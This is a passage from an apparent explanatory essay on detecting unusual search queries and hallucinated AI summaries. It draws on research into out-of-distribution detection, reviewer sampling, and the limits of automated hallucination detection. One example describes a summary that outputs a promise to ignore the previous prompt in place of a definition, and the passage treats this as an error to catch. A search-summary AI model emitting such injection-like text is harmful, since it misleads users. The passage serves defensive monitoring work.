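One remedy is to narrow the detector's scope. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend looking for specific, clearly defined errors, such as a model not knowing a given name, instead of every kind of hallucination. A narrow scope also has a clearer boundary than the open web. A search company could build a detector only for queries that ask what a saying means, check each phrase against dictionaries and dialect records, and then measure the error rates for that type of query. This detector would not help with "disregard", and rare sayings would still cause errors.

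Training a detector on varied examples of bad queries helps it catch more of them, but mainly those similar to the examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the last. It then correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This suggests that training a search detector on random typing would do little to help it catch queries with false premises.

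Such training can also have side effects. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be unsure about unrelated pictures, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures fell by more than 10%. A search company can avoid harming its summary model by training a separate detector, but that detector might still flag too many harmless queries.

Live traffic is a useful source of varied examples, because it contains the strange queries that people really type. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, developed a method that learns from such a mixture without labels:

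1. Train a classifier on labelled familiar examples.
2. For each example from live traffic, compute how training on it would change the classifier, and subtract the average change for familiar examples.
3. Find the direction in which these differences are largest, and treat the examples that lie far along it as probable outliers.
4. Train a detector to separate the familiar examples from the probable outliers.

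Du and colleagues proved limits on the method's error rate under certain conditions, including that the outliers differ enough from the familiar data and that the classifier is accurate. In one set of image tests, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the method wrongly accepted 1.88% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 7.80% for the most similar earlier method.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which assume that a method sees no unfamiliar examples during training. In the example with one unfamiliar number, live traffic would reveal the number because it keeps turning up. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of outlier already in the traffic. It also applies only to detecting unusual queries, so reviewers would still have to find out which of them get bad summaries.

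Retesting on fresh queries shows whether a detector has become less accurate. Suppose reviewers check 500 random summaries a week from queries that the detector let through, and find five bad ones. The true rate is then probably between 0.3% and 2.3%, so a later rise to 5% would be easy to notice. But a new kind of query that makes up one in 10,000 searches would be missing from that week's sample 95% of the time. So reviewers should also check a separate sample of queries that are new or quickly becoming popular.

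Checking the drafted answer as well as the query can catch failures on familiar queries. A promise to ignore the previous prompt is plainly not a definition of "disregard", however common the query is. Methods for detecting unusual inputs can also help check answers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts two scores designed for classifiers to find wrong answers from language models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the scores performed about as well as other methods that need only one answer.

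Checking answers also has a formal limit. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied a detector that must eventually decide whether a model ever produces false statements. If the detector learns only from true statements, detection is impossible for most collections of possible worlds, because a statement missing from its examples may be false or may just not have come up yet. If it also receives false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every collection the theory covers.

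That is a good reason for reviewers to label bad summaries as well as good ones. But the positive result assumes that every possible statement eventually gets a correct label, and it sets no limit on how long that takes. Reviewers can label only a tiny fraction of summaries, so a detector trained on their labels still depends on the next error resembling one they have already seen.
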